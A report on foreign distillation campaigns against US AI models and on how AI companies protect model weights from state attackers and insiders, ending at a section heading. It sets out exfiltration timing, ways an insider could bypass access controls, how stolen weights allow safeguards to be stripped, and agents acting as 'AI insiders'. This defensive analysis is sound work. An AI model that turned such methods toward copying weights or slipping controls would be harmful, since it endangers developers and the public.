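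In the White House memorandum of 23 April, Kratsios wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems" by foreign entities, mainly in China. He promised to share information with American companies and help them coordinate their defences. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had just approved a bill to list the organisations responsible and authorise sanctions on them. The memorandum was about distillation, but the Washington Examiner's headline called it "industrial-scale espionage", which readers could easily have taken to mean spies or break-ins.

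On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), issued a joint advisory on distillation. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a weaker charge than saying the government directed the extraction, and "likely" qualifies it further. The agencies advised American companies to watch for suspicious traffic and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. In their summary of the campaigns, they did not accuse any of the six companies of stealing model weights.

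Some of the details in the advisory can't be right as written. The agencies state that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, while OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025 and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but both American models still came out after the period the agencies give. Their list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download. The companies' reports independently support the overall accusation, but these slips are a reason to be careful with the advisory's lists.

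Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* points out that the best Chinese models have consistently trailed the best American ones by a few months, and argues that repeated distillation explains this better than independent innovation. Toner thought distillation was unlikely to be the only reason, or even the main one, that Chinese companies keep up.

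Nobody can settle this from outside. CNAS explains that a proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that analysts don't have. Toner's view seems the safer one for now. One would also expect a steady lag from companies that have good engineers and read published research but own fewer chips. Even the hawkish Harris and Harris credit DeepSeek with three new techniques that together made its use of computing power more than ten times as efficient.

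Distillation would worry US officials even if it explained only a small part of China's progress. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that an August 2026 review by Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found that Chinese researchers were increasingly using distillation to build models for military applications.

### China's replies

China rejected the September advisory almost at once. Its foreign ministry called the claims unfounded accusations and smears, according to Stan (2026), *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer on 9 September, reported in Chinese in Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026). Its spokesperson said the accusations had no basis in fact or law. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that AI companies everywhere use, including American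 ones, and accused Washington of presenting the commercial interests of a few firms as a matter of national security. The spokesperson offered talks but threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies.

The ministry is right that distillation is standard, as Anthropic and the three agencies also say. The dispute is about access. The spokesperson did not address the fraudulent accounts, but called the geographic restrictions in American companies' user agreements unfair terms that some firms impose by abusing their market position. Whether someone sees the Chinese developers as committing fraud or as customers getting around a discriminatory rule depends on whether they think a company may choose its customers.

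The spokesperson also accused Washington of double standards, saying that American companies distil Chinese models on a large scale and admit it in their technical reports. But the ministry itself says that Chinese developers offer their open models to companies around the world, which weakens the comparison, because an American company can distil one without lying about who it is.

Two days later the ministry responded to remarks by Michael Ellis, the deputy director of the CIA. According to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026), Ellis had said that the United States was widening its espionage against China and that Chinese companies in fields such as AI were legitimate targets. The ministry demanded that the espionage stop. Ellis's remarks don't refute the accusations against China, but they gave the ministry a better argument, because they make it harder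 for Washington to object on principle to spying on AI companies.

### Has China stolen a leading model's weights?

No court, government or company had publicly confirmed such a theft by September 2026. Harris and Harris come closest to a public claim, writing that insiders told them between 2022 and early 2024 that "nation-state actors" were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. They don't name a model or a country, or explain how the insiders knew. None of the public cases they cite in support involves weights.

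The known thefts that Toner listed for the Judiciary Committee in April 2026 didn't involve model weights either. In August, Banks was still asking how difficult it would be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful unreleased models, in questions his office published.

An intelligence service that had stolen a model would have every reason to use it quietly, so the absence of similar models in China offers little reassurance. In 2024 Edouard Harris told The Washington Times a second-hand story about a security official at an AI lab who wasn't worried about Chinese theft. The official's reasoning, according to Tech Newsday's *Top AI Labs Have Minimal Defense Against Espionage, Researchers Say*, was that no such models had appeared there.

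The company might not notice the theft, either. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris about a flaw that would have let any employee copy weights off the company's servers undetected, and said it went unfixed for months. A company that did notice a theft might not disclose it. OpenAI's 2023 breach became public only in July 2024, through the press. Governments may also classify what they know.

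The distillation campaigns are better evidence than the silence. A company that had Claude's weights could generate unlimited answers on its own machines, with no accounts for Anthropic to ban. It could also read the reasoning that American developers hide. It is hard to see why MiniMax or Alibaba would run millions of exchanges through false accounts if they already had the model. They might do it to save computing power, because those exchanges run on the American company's chips. But MiniMax switched quickly to Anthropic's newest release, which suggests that it had no other way to get at it.

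Several of the accused companies also publish their models' weights. An American developer could compare those weights with its own and would probably recognise a direct copy.

So the accused companies probably did not have regular access to the weights of the latest American models, at least until mid-2026. But a Chinese intelligence service could hold a stolen model it has never shared with them, and someone could have taken an older model undetected.

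## Can AI companies protect model weights from a state attacker?

AI companies probably can't protect their model weights if a leading intelligence service makes stealing them one of its top priorities. RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet build defences that strong, and the engineers now drafting a standard for such defences are aiming for 2028 or 2029. None of the nine companies publicly claims to have them already. The companies may well keep out criminals and some routine state hacking. But few name the attackers they expect to stop, so the senators' third question has no full public answer.

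### What a thief could do with stolen weights

The senators' comparison of model weights to a finished product is roughly right if the thief has the right computers. The thief could run the model unmonitored and also retrain it. Google DeepMind (2025) warned that access to weights lets someone remove most of a model's safeguards, such as its training to refuse help with weapons. The thief could also study the weights, which reveal some of the techniques used to develop the model, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out.

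To run a stolen model, an attacker would need enough chips to hold it in memory. A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, would fill one terabyte. If each chip had 100 gigabytes of memory, the attacker would need at least ten chips, plus some spare memory for the text the model is processing. A cluster that small could serve a team of hackers. Offering the model to a whole country would take many thousands of chips, and the United States restricts exports of the best ones to China.

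The attacker would also need software that splits the model across the chips and runs it efficiently. Developers often write this software for their own hardware, and moving a model from Google's chips to another company's would take some work. But anyone can download serving software for free, and Chinese companies already run very large models, such as the trillion-parameter one Moonshot published in July 2025. Engineers like Moonshot's could probably get a stolen model running without much trouble.

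A thief who took a model's weights would not get the training data, the tools and apps built around the model, or the people who know how to make the next one. The stolen copy would soon be out of date. If better algorithms still halved the computing power needed every eight months, as they did from 2012 to 2023, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $50 million to match after eight months and $12.5 million after two years, even if chips got no cheaper. The best Chinese models already trail the best American ones by only a few months, so stealing a released model might give a Chinese developer a one-time gain of those few months.

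A state might not need longer than that. If an intelligence service used the model for six weeks to find flaws in American software, it could keep exploiting those flaws after the model was out of date. A thief could also take a model that nobody outside the company has used. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic was holding such a model. The company said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. A foreign government would probably value those weights more than the weights of any model on sale, because it couldn't get access to the unreleased model by opening an account under a false name.

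### Insights that fit in a conversation

Harris and Harris claim that a researcher could pass on key insights in a ten-minute conversation. If they're right, a company could guard its weights perfectly and still lose much of its advantage.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly support them. The experts they consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible for every kind of attacker, even amateurs. But only some insights are short enough to pass on in a conversation, such as "train the model this way and it needs half the data." Much of what Google knew about running its AI chips was too long for that, which is presumably why Ding copied 14,000 pages.

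Weights can be used immediately but go out of date. The recipient of an insight has to understand it, write the code and pay for a training run, but can then use it in every later model. A company with good engineers and too few chips might prefer the insight, because an insight that halves the computing power needed for training would help as much as doubling the company's chips.

The ten-minute claim is a good reason not to rely on weight security alone, but it doesn't justify neglecting weight security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat suitable protection of the weights as a precondition for protecting insights.

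### Why companies limit outgoing traffic

The size of model weights helps the defender, because large files take longer to copy. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, a thief could copy the one-terabyte model above (8 trillion bits) in about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits a second, slower than many home connections, it would take about nine days.

Those extra days give the company more chances to notice. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) uses a simple model in which the company has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the thief each day, so he stays undetected for *T* days with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. The figures below apply that formula to the one-terabyte example, with a 10% daily chance of detection chosen only for illustration.

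| Outgoing speed | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Chance of finishing undetected | Time if compressed to a quarter | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 99% | 33 minutes | Over 99% |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 38% | 2.3 days | 78% |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | Under 0.01% | 23 days | 9% |

A company that limits its traffic needs a wide margin, as the last two columns show, because a thief may be willing to shrink the model first and accept somewhat worse answers.

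Unlike most other defences, a firm cap on outgoing data works even if the company doesn't know how the attacker got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the example that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that. The cap has to be built into hardware, because an attacker who controls the software could remove a limit set only in software.

A company can cap outgoing data and still serve its customers because text takes up far less space than weights. A token is about four bytes, so even a cap of 10 megabits a second could let through around 300,000 tokens every second. Text also compresses much better than weights, so the company can set the cap even lower. For the most capable models, *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests having the guarded model send out only very short answers to a weaker model's questions, while the weaker model writes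 the full reply to the customer.

Anthropic limited outgoing traffic when it strengthened its security in May 2025, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how much such limits help. Some called them incredibly useful and said they need not get in anyone's way, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. A company that serves hundreds of millions of people has to let a lot of data out somewhere. Network limits also don't stop someone from copying the weights onto a portable drive, and a thumb-sized drive can hold a terabyte.

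### RAND's five levels

Companies and policymakers now mostly discuss weight security using a scale from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and AI company security staff, and defined five security levels (SLs), each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Strong passwords, regular updates, ordinary cloud security |
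| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers; security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, and interfaces that make copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data; weights shielded even while in use; four layers |
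| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters; eight layers |

The senators asked about "PRC threat actors", which on this scale could mean at least two kinds of operation. A leading state can run more than a hundred standard operations a year, and SL4 is meant to stop most of those. The phishing emails sent to OpenAI's staff in 2024 look like a standard operation or something less advanced. SL5 is meant for the handful of operations on which a government will spend as much as it needs to. A company could truthfully tell the senators that it can handle standard operations but not that handful.

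RAND listed 38 methods of attack in nine groups. They range from exploiting software flaws and stealing passwords to tampering with equipment before delivery, breaking into buildings, and bribing or threatening staff. Strong defenses against one group don't make up for weak defenses against another, so a company that guards its main servers well could still lose the model through a forgotten copy. In a talk titled *Security*, the head of the effort to write an SL5 standard said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, though she expected companies to phase this out.

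At SL5, a company would keep its weights on a network with no connection to the outside world except when serving customers. It would buy hardware and software only from extremely reliable suppliers or make its own, and search for unknown flaws before attackers found them. Staff could not plug in an outside device even to fix an urgent fault. RAND avoided measures that would need wholly new science, but much of the required equipment did not exist in 2024. RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

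These levels are based on expert judgement rather than measurement, and the experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. They had little public evidence to settle the disagreement. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

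The measures may also be out of date. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal by Nevo, the lead researcher on the RAND report, warned that AI models would increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. A company that did everything on the SL3 list in 2024 may no longer be safe from the criminals those measures were meant to stop.

### Work on the highest level since 2024

The most detailed plan for SL5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security strategists founded in March 2025. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the first draft of that plan, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, expertise years ahead of anything public, several years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion.

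Their design confines all work on the most sensitive models to an isolated network. The network contains "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which hold the weights and the few systems that need direct access to them. Researchers elsewhere on the network can send in code and questions, but the code must pass testing and carry a digital signature before it runs. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclaves. This limit should keep the weights in even if every other defence fails unnoticed, as long as the model is much bigger than the answers it needs to send.

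Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the AI chips then on sale did not fully protect a model from someone who controlled the computer around them, and that chipmakers did not promise that the chips would resist physical attack. They also acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that an attacker has poisoned. They don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether any long-distance link between enclaves could withstand a state attacker. If no link could, companies would have to move large files on encrypted drives and might not be able to train one model across several sites.

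Companies aren't expected to adopt all this at once. The SL5 draft is meant to put them in a position, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. Buildings and chips take years, so companies would have to start on those now. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but their employers haven't necessarily agreed to follow it.

Anthropic has partly tested the idea. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, which is how soon it thought powerful AI might arrive. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by 19 October the company had built a prototype of its main research systems under what it calls extreme security practices. It used the prototype mostly to find out how much such practices would reduce productivity, and did not build physical security to match. It plans to run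 some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

Some SL5 requirements may be beyond any company. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only a government can provide the secure sites and the counterintelligence support needed to catch spies sent by another state. The paper seems right about counterintelligence, because a company can't legally tap a foreign agent's phone or recruit informants in Beijing. It is less obviously right about secure sites, because private contractors already build and run facilities for secret government work.

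### What the nine companies promise

Anthropic has published the most about its plans, including what they don't cover. In May 2025, as it prepared to apply a stricter set of protections called ASL-3, it changed its policy so that the security part no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The earlier wording had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's version history (2026). The same policy covered state hackers who attack broadly, but not state programmes that single the company out.

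Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at SL4 once AI can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or can automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic says it can't commit to that level alone. It promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to work on defences against the best-resourced attackers. In its roadmap, Anthropic says it hopes to stay "highly protected against most attackers'" attempts to steal weights, but it will not guarantee any particular level of protection against future ones.

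OpenAI lists its defences without saying which attackers they are meant to stop. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with Californian and European law, OpenAI says it encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access, and restricts outgoing traffic by default where it runs models. Outside auditors check its security programme against two common standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. These audits are useful, but companies of all kinds pass them, and they don't show that OpenAI could keep out an intelligence service.

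Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets a more specific minimum in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which it updated in April. According to an independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the new standard for misuse risks, "Security Level 2+", adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. By that description, the standard does not cover state attackers. The same analysis criticises the framework for relying on Google's own judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

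*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies and found that protecting weights was a common element. The twelve include Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. METR used versions from before 2026, which the companies may since have changed. Microsoft aimed to protect its high-risk models from most cybercrime groups and insiders. xAI claimed to be secure against motivated non-state attackers. Meta and Amazon promised in more general terms to prevent theft. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab aren't among the twelve, and neither appears to have published such a policy.

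| Company | Latest framework known | Protection claimed for weights | State attackers and sophisticated insiders | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | ASL-3 or better | ASL-3 excluded targeted state attacks and sophisticated insiders in 2025; no guarantee now | Outside review of its risk reports |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | A list of controls, with no RAND level | Insider controls listed; state attackers not named | SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits; outside testing |
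| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, April 2026 | SL2+ for misuse risks | Insiders covered; states outside the stated standard | Limited |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, 2025 | Against most cybercrime groups, for high-risk models | Insiders covered; states not promised | Outside testers where appropriate |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | General promise to prevent theft | No specific promise | None known for weights |
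| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, 2025 | General promise to prevent unauthorised access | No specific promise | None known for weights |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, 2025 | Against a motivated non-state attacker | States not covered | None known for weights |
| Safe Superintelligence | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Thinking Machines Lab | None known | None known | None known | None known |

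A company's defences may be stronger than its public promises suggest. Google has defended itself against state hackers for well over a decade, and its security is presumably better than the SL2+ label implies. Companies also have good reason to withhold details. Anthropic, for example, redacts parts of its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers. But a company that publishes a detailed list of controls may still be vulnerable. RAND counts Google and Microsoft among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. Until someone independent tests these companies' weight security against a named level, readers have only the companies' own accounts. The outside audits that several have promised the White House could help, depending on what the auditors examine.

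A recent failure at Anthropic gives a glimpse of how its defences work in practice. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to the company's models, though they took no weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two of them. Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes.

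The case is mildly reassuring about the weights, because people who could use a model without permission didn't copy it. It is less reassuring about detection, since the contractors weren't spies and Anthropic still didn't catch them by itself.

### Would strong security give up the lead?

The main argument against going straight to SL5 is that it would slow research down. Thiergart and colleagues would ban wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls from the rooms where staff handle protected models. A researcher who wanted to try an idea on the model would have to wait for someone to test and approve the code. Researchers used to trying many ideas in an afternoon would resent these restrictions, and some might leave for a company with looser rules.

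Safeguards have already delayed at least one large project. OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns by trial and error, while it strengthened its controls, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI mainly wanted to contain its own models, not stop thieves, but the two kinds of protection overlap and have some of the same drawbacks.

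A company that accepts such delays alone could fall behind rivals that don't. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic justified rewriting its policy in February 2026 by arguing that if careful developers slow down while others carry on, the least careful ones end up in front. This argument may still be right even though it is convenient for any company that would rather not slow down. *AI Security Priorities* describes the same problem in economic terms, explaining that each extra layer of protection costs the company more, while much of the benefit goes to the rest of the country.

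Harris and Harris reply that until the companies are secure, "there is no lead for us to lose". National security professionals described to them a scenario in which an American company gets close to superintelligence, and China then copies what it needs, sabotages the company's remaining work, and has its own developers finish the stolen technology.

The distillation campaigns suggest that they overstate the present risk. A company with weak security loses only what someone actually steals, and the rest of the lead survives. But their argument gets stronger as models become more capable. The theft of a chatbot that everyone can rent does commercial harm, while a stolen model that can do the work of a research department might let the thief catch up and keep advancing.

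That suggests matching protection to the risk each model poses. Arnold (2025) proposes in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that the government leave low-risk models alone and treat the most dangerous ones almost like state secrets, with audited data centres and security clearances for staff. He thinks it is hopeless to ask commercial companies to defend themselves against a determined state. His plan would give officials a lot of control over private research and require them to identify the dangerous models before anyone stole them. Still, it would limit the heaviest costs to a few systems, and the public would share some of those costs.

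The trade-off may also change as companies use AI differently. In 2024 RAND assumed that a leading model would have to be online for customers, which makes isolation very hard. Thiergart and colleagues expect companies to use their most valuable models more for internal research. A model with no customers is much easier to cut off from the internet. Researchers would still have to work in locked rooms and put up with delays, and Anthropic has not yet published an estimate, based on its prototype, of how much work they would lose.

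## How can a company guard against its own staff?

A company can limit how many people can copy its model weights and make sure none of them can do it alone. Identifying a spy in advance is much harder. In answering the senators' first question, on vetting and monitoring, a company should therefore explain what each employee can do alone, as well as how it chose them.

### Who can reach the weights

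Four groups in an AI company work close to the weights. Engineers who train a model run programs that constantly change the weights and regularly save copies in case a machine fails. Other engineers load the finished weights onto the chips that answer customers. Some safety researchers look inside the model as it runs, or retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. Infrastructure staff maintain the storage, networks and encryption keys that everyone else depends on. Most other employees, including many who test the model, need only its answers.

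In question 4, the senators ask about "indirect" as well as direct access. People with indirect access are much harder to count than people with permission to open the files, who would be easy to list. For example, an administrator who isn't allowed to read the weights might still be able to change the software on a server that runs the model. That software has to read the weights, so she could add a few lines that send a copy somewhere else. The storage system would record an approved program reading a file as usual, and her name wouldn't appear in that record.

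Other people may have power over the administrator's account. A help desk colleague who can reset her login could pose as her, and whoever assigns permissions could give himself the same permissions. To count everyone who could gain this access, a company would have to list the people who control each system that handles weights, then the people who control those people's accounts, and so on until it found no new names.

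In May 2025 Anthropic published a workable definition, which distinguished employees who had lasting access to "systems that process model weights", or could request temporary access, from those who had neither. The people with access are probably close to the group the senators had in mind in question 4. But they are also the "sophisticated" insiders whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard did not have to cover.

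Anthropic also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs, but the senators had asked for a different figure. The most informative answer to question 4 would separate the people who can read the weights at any time, those who can get permission on request, and those who can change the software or permissions on the machines involved. Congress could then compare companies even if they defined "indirect" differently.

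A count of people would also leave out AI agents. An agent that administers a company's servers may have the same permissions as a human administrator. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) calls such systems "AI insiders" and argues that conventional cybersecurity is not enough to deal with them.

### Checks before hiring

Before hiring someone, a company can confirm their degrees and past jobs, speak to referees and look for criminal convictions. This catches people who lie about their past and some who have stolen before. The main drawback is the delay in hiring, which may lose a good candidate to a rival if the process is slow.

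The US government goes much further before it gives someone a security clearance, which is permission to see classified information. Applicants fill in a long form about their relatives and contacts abroad, debts, drug use and former homes, and lying on it is a crime. Investigators check official records and may interview neighbours and colleagues. After granting the clearance, the government keeps checking for problems such as arrests and serious debts. Some agencies also use polygraphs, or lie detectors.

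A private employer can't do most of this. It can't search intelligence files, so it wouldn't learn that an applicant's old classmate now recruits spies. It generally needs the applicant's written permission to buy a background report, and the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen applicants. It also can't get security clearances for staff who handle only its own trade secrets, because the government grants clearances for classified work.

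Clearances don't catch everyone either. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes personnel security as underdeveloped and says many of its practices have "little solid basis in evidence".

Even a very accurate test would struggle, because spies are rare. Suppose 2,000 people have access to a company's weights and one of them is a spy. The company uses a test that catches 90% of spies and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average, the results would be:

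| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Innocent people | 20 | 1,979 | 1,999 |

The chance that a flagged person is the spy is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 20), or about 4%. If the company dismissed everyone the test flagged, it would lose about 20 innocent employees and still have a one-in-ten chance of missing the spy.

A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's. If it were equally accurate and the company gave it only to the people already flagged, someone who failed both would have about an 80% chance of being the spy. But the chance of missing the spy would rise to 19%. The errors of real checks also tend to overlap. An innocent researcher with large debts and a brother overseas, for example, may worry every investigator who reads her file.

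Reducing access works better. If one of a company's 2,000 employees is a spy and the company gives access to 100 of them, chosen without regard to loyalty, the chance that the spy is among them is 5%. The same test would then wrongly flag about one person instead of 20. RAND advised AI companies in 2024 to cut the number of people authorised to access model weights.

Early checks also can't detect a decision that an employee hasn't made yet. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before he started copying files. A company can repeat its checks on people in sensitive jobs, but the same calculation applies to each check.

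### Limits on what one person can do

Under a rule known as least privilege, a company gives each employee only the access their job requires. An engineer who improves the chatbot's website can't open the weights, and a thief who steals her password can't either. The company has to update permissions as people change projects. If the limits are too strict, researchers wait for access or get around the limits by asking a colleague to fetch what they need.

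OpenAI has reportedly applied a similar rule to ideas. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, drawing on a Financial Times report from July 2025, describes "information tenting", which limits employees to projects they have clearance for. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff working on it could discuss it only with colleagues who had access to the project. The company also reportedly introduced biometric access controls and kept internal systems offline unless someone approved a connection. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) adds that OpenAI vetted staff more closely. OpenAI said the changes were part of a broader investment in security, not a response to a particular incident.

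Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make this kind of separation the central principle for protecting insights. With it, one disloyal researcher can reveal only part of what the company knows, but honest researchers can't see when another team has already solved their problem. A company that wants to keep out the most capable states faces much greater drawbacks, because it might have to restrict remote work, travel and communication as well.

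Some people will still need the weights. At Anthropic, an employee who needs them has to log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and a second person has to approve the request at that moment. The permission expires automatically. A thief with one employee's account therefore can't get the weights without deceiving or recruiting someone else. The weakness is that the second person may be busy and may trust the colleague who is asking, and will probably read requests less carefully after seeing many routine ones that day.

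The administrator who could change the server's software would get around this control unless the company applied a similar rule to code. In 2025 Anthropic required extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code, along with digital signatures that show who made them. It used its own model, Claude, to help review routine changes so that engineers waited less. It also said it was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, which matter because an insider is well placed to know where they are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the company has kept improving these safeguards since.

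A company can also keep the weights in a closed environment, like the enclaves in the SL5 draft. Researchers run their experiments there and take out only the results, so they never have a copy to put on a portable drive. This is probably the best protection against theft by someone who has a legitimate reason to use the weights, but it slows work because researchers have to wait for approvals and can't move the files to their own machines to find a fault. The people who run the environment still have to be able to repair it, so they need two-person approval too.

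### Logs, alerts and departures

Logs record who opened, changed or copied what. They can deter employees who know about them, and they help investigators after a theft. But to stop a theft in progress, a company needs software that raises an alert at once and someone with the authority to act on it. Anthropic analyses its security logs automatically and sets traps such as honeypots, which are decoy systems or files that nobody has an honest reason to open.

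Alerts, like screening, produce false alarms. If employees generate 100,000 log entries a day and a rule wrongly flags one in 10,000, security staff get ten false alarms a day and soon learn to expect an innocent explanation. Employees may also resent being watched, so monitoring the few systems that hold model weights is easier to justify than monitoring everyone's messages.

A lawsuit by xAI shows that a company can have many of these controls and still be late to detect an alleged theft. In August 2025, xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, for allegedly stealing trade secrets about its model, Grok. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI says he copied them to his own devices on 25 July and resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says it found the copying on 11 August in a routine review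 of its security logs, and that he then admitted it in a handwritten note with his lawyer present.

According to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*, xAI's complaint lists background checks, security training and encrypted work devices among its precautions. But Li, the engineer, had access to parts of "the entirety of xAI's technology stack", so the company had done little to limit what one person could take. He allegedly renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs.

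The review took place 17 days after the alleged copying. Someone with a fast connection could copy a model's weights within hours, so a check every few weeks can only detect the theft after it has happened.

When an employee leaves, a company normally closes their accounts, collects their equipment and has them certify that they have kept nothing. Li signed such a certificate on 1 August, but xAI says it was false. These steps stop former employees from using their old passwords, and the signed statement may help the company in court, but they come too late to stop someone copying files before they resign. As soon as someone in a sensitive job resigns, a company could cut off their access to model weights and search the previous few months of logs. It would lose little beyond some of the person's work during their notice period.

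The alleged destination was an American rival. PPC Land describes Li as a Chinese national, so the headcount in question 5 would have included him, but neither account mentions a foreign state. xAI also sued OpenAI, but Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case for the second time in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She ruled that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. A company whose employee takes secrets to a new employer may therefore get little help from suing that employer.

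### A recorder behind the television

Controls on files don't protect conversations. In October 2026 prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and OpenAI engineer, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that on 30 September OpenAI staff found a recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI believed it had been there for about two days.

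Alfozan is presumed innocent. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) reports that prosecutors had alleged no motive and had not accused any government of directing him. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Its file controls may have worked, or he may never have tried to get past them.

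Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, on 17 August, six weeks before the recorder appeared, Alfozan began asking a workplace software tool where executives and outside partners met. Those questions may have been a warning, but plenty of employees ask where a meeting is, and an alert would mostly have flagged employees with ordinary reasons for asking. A company would do better to lock the rooms and search them regularly. Anthropic had already included hidden surveillance devices in the threats it planned for in 2025.

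The case is still at an early stage. A judge kept Alfozan in custody in October because he might flee, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). In November, the judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. His lawyer had argued that prosecutors admitted finding "no new evidence" that he was stealing trade secrets, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the investigation wasn't over. By 3 December they were asking the court to return him to custody, KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reports.

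### Weaknesses the companies share

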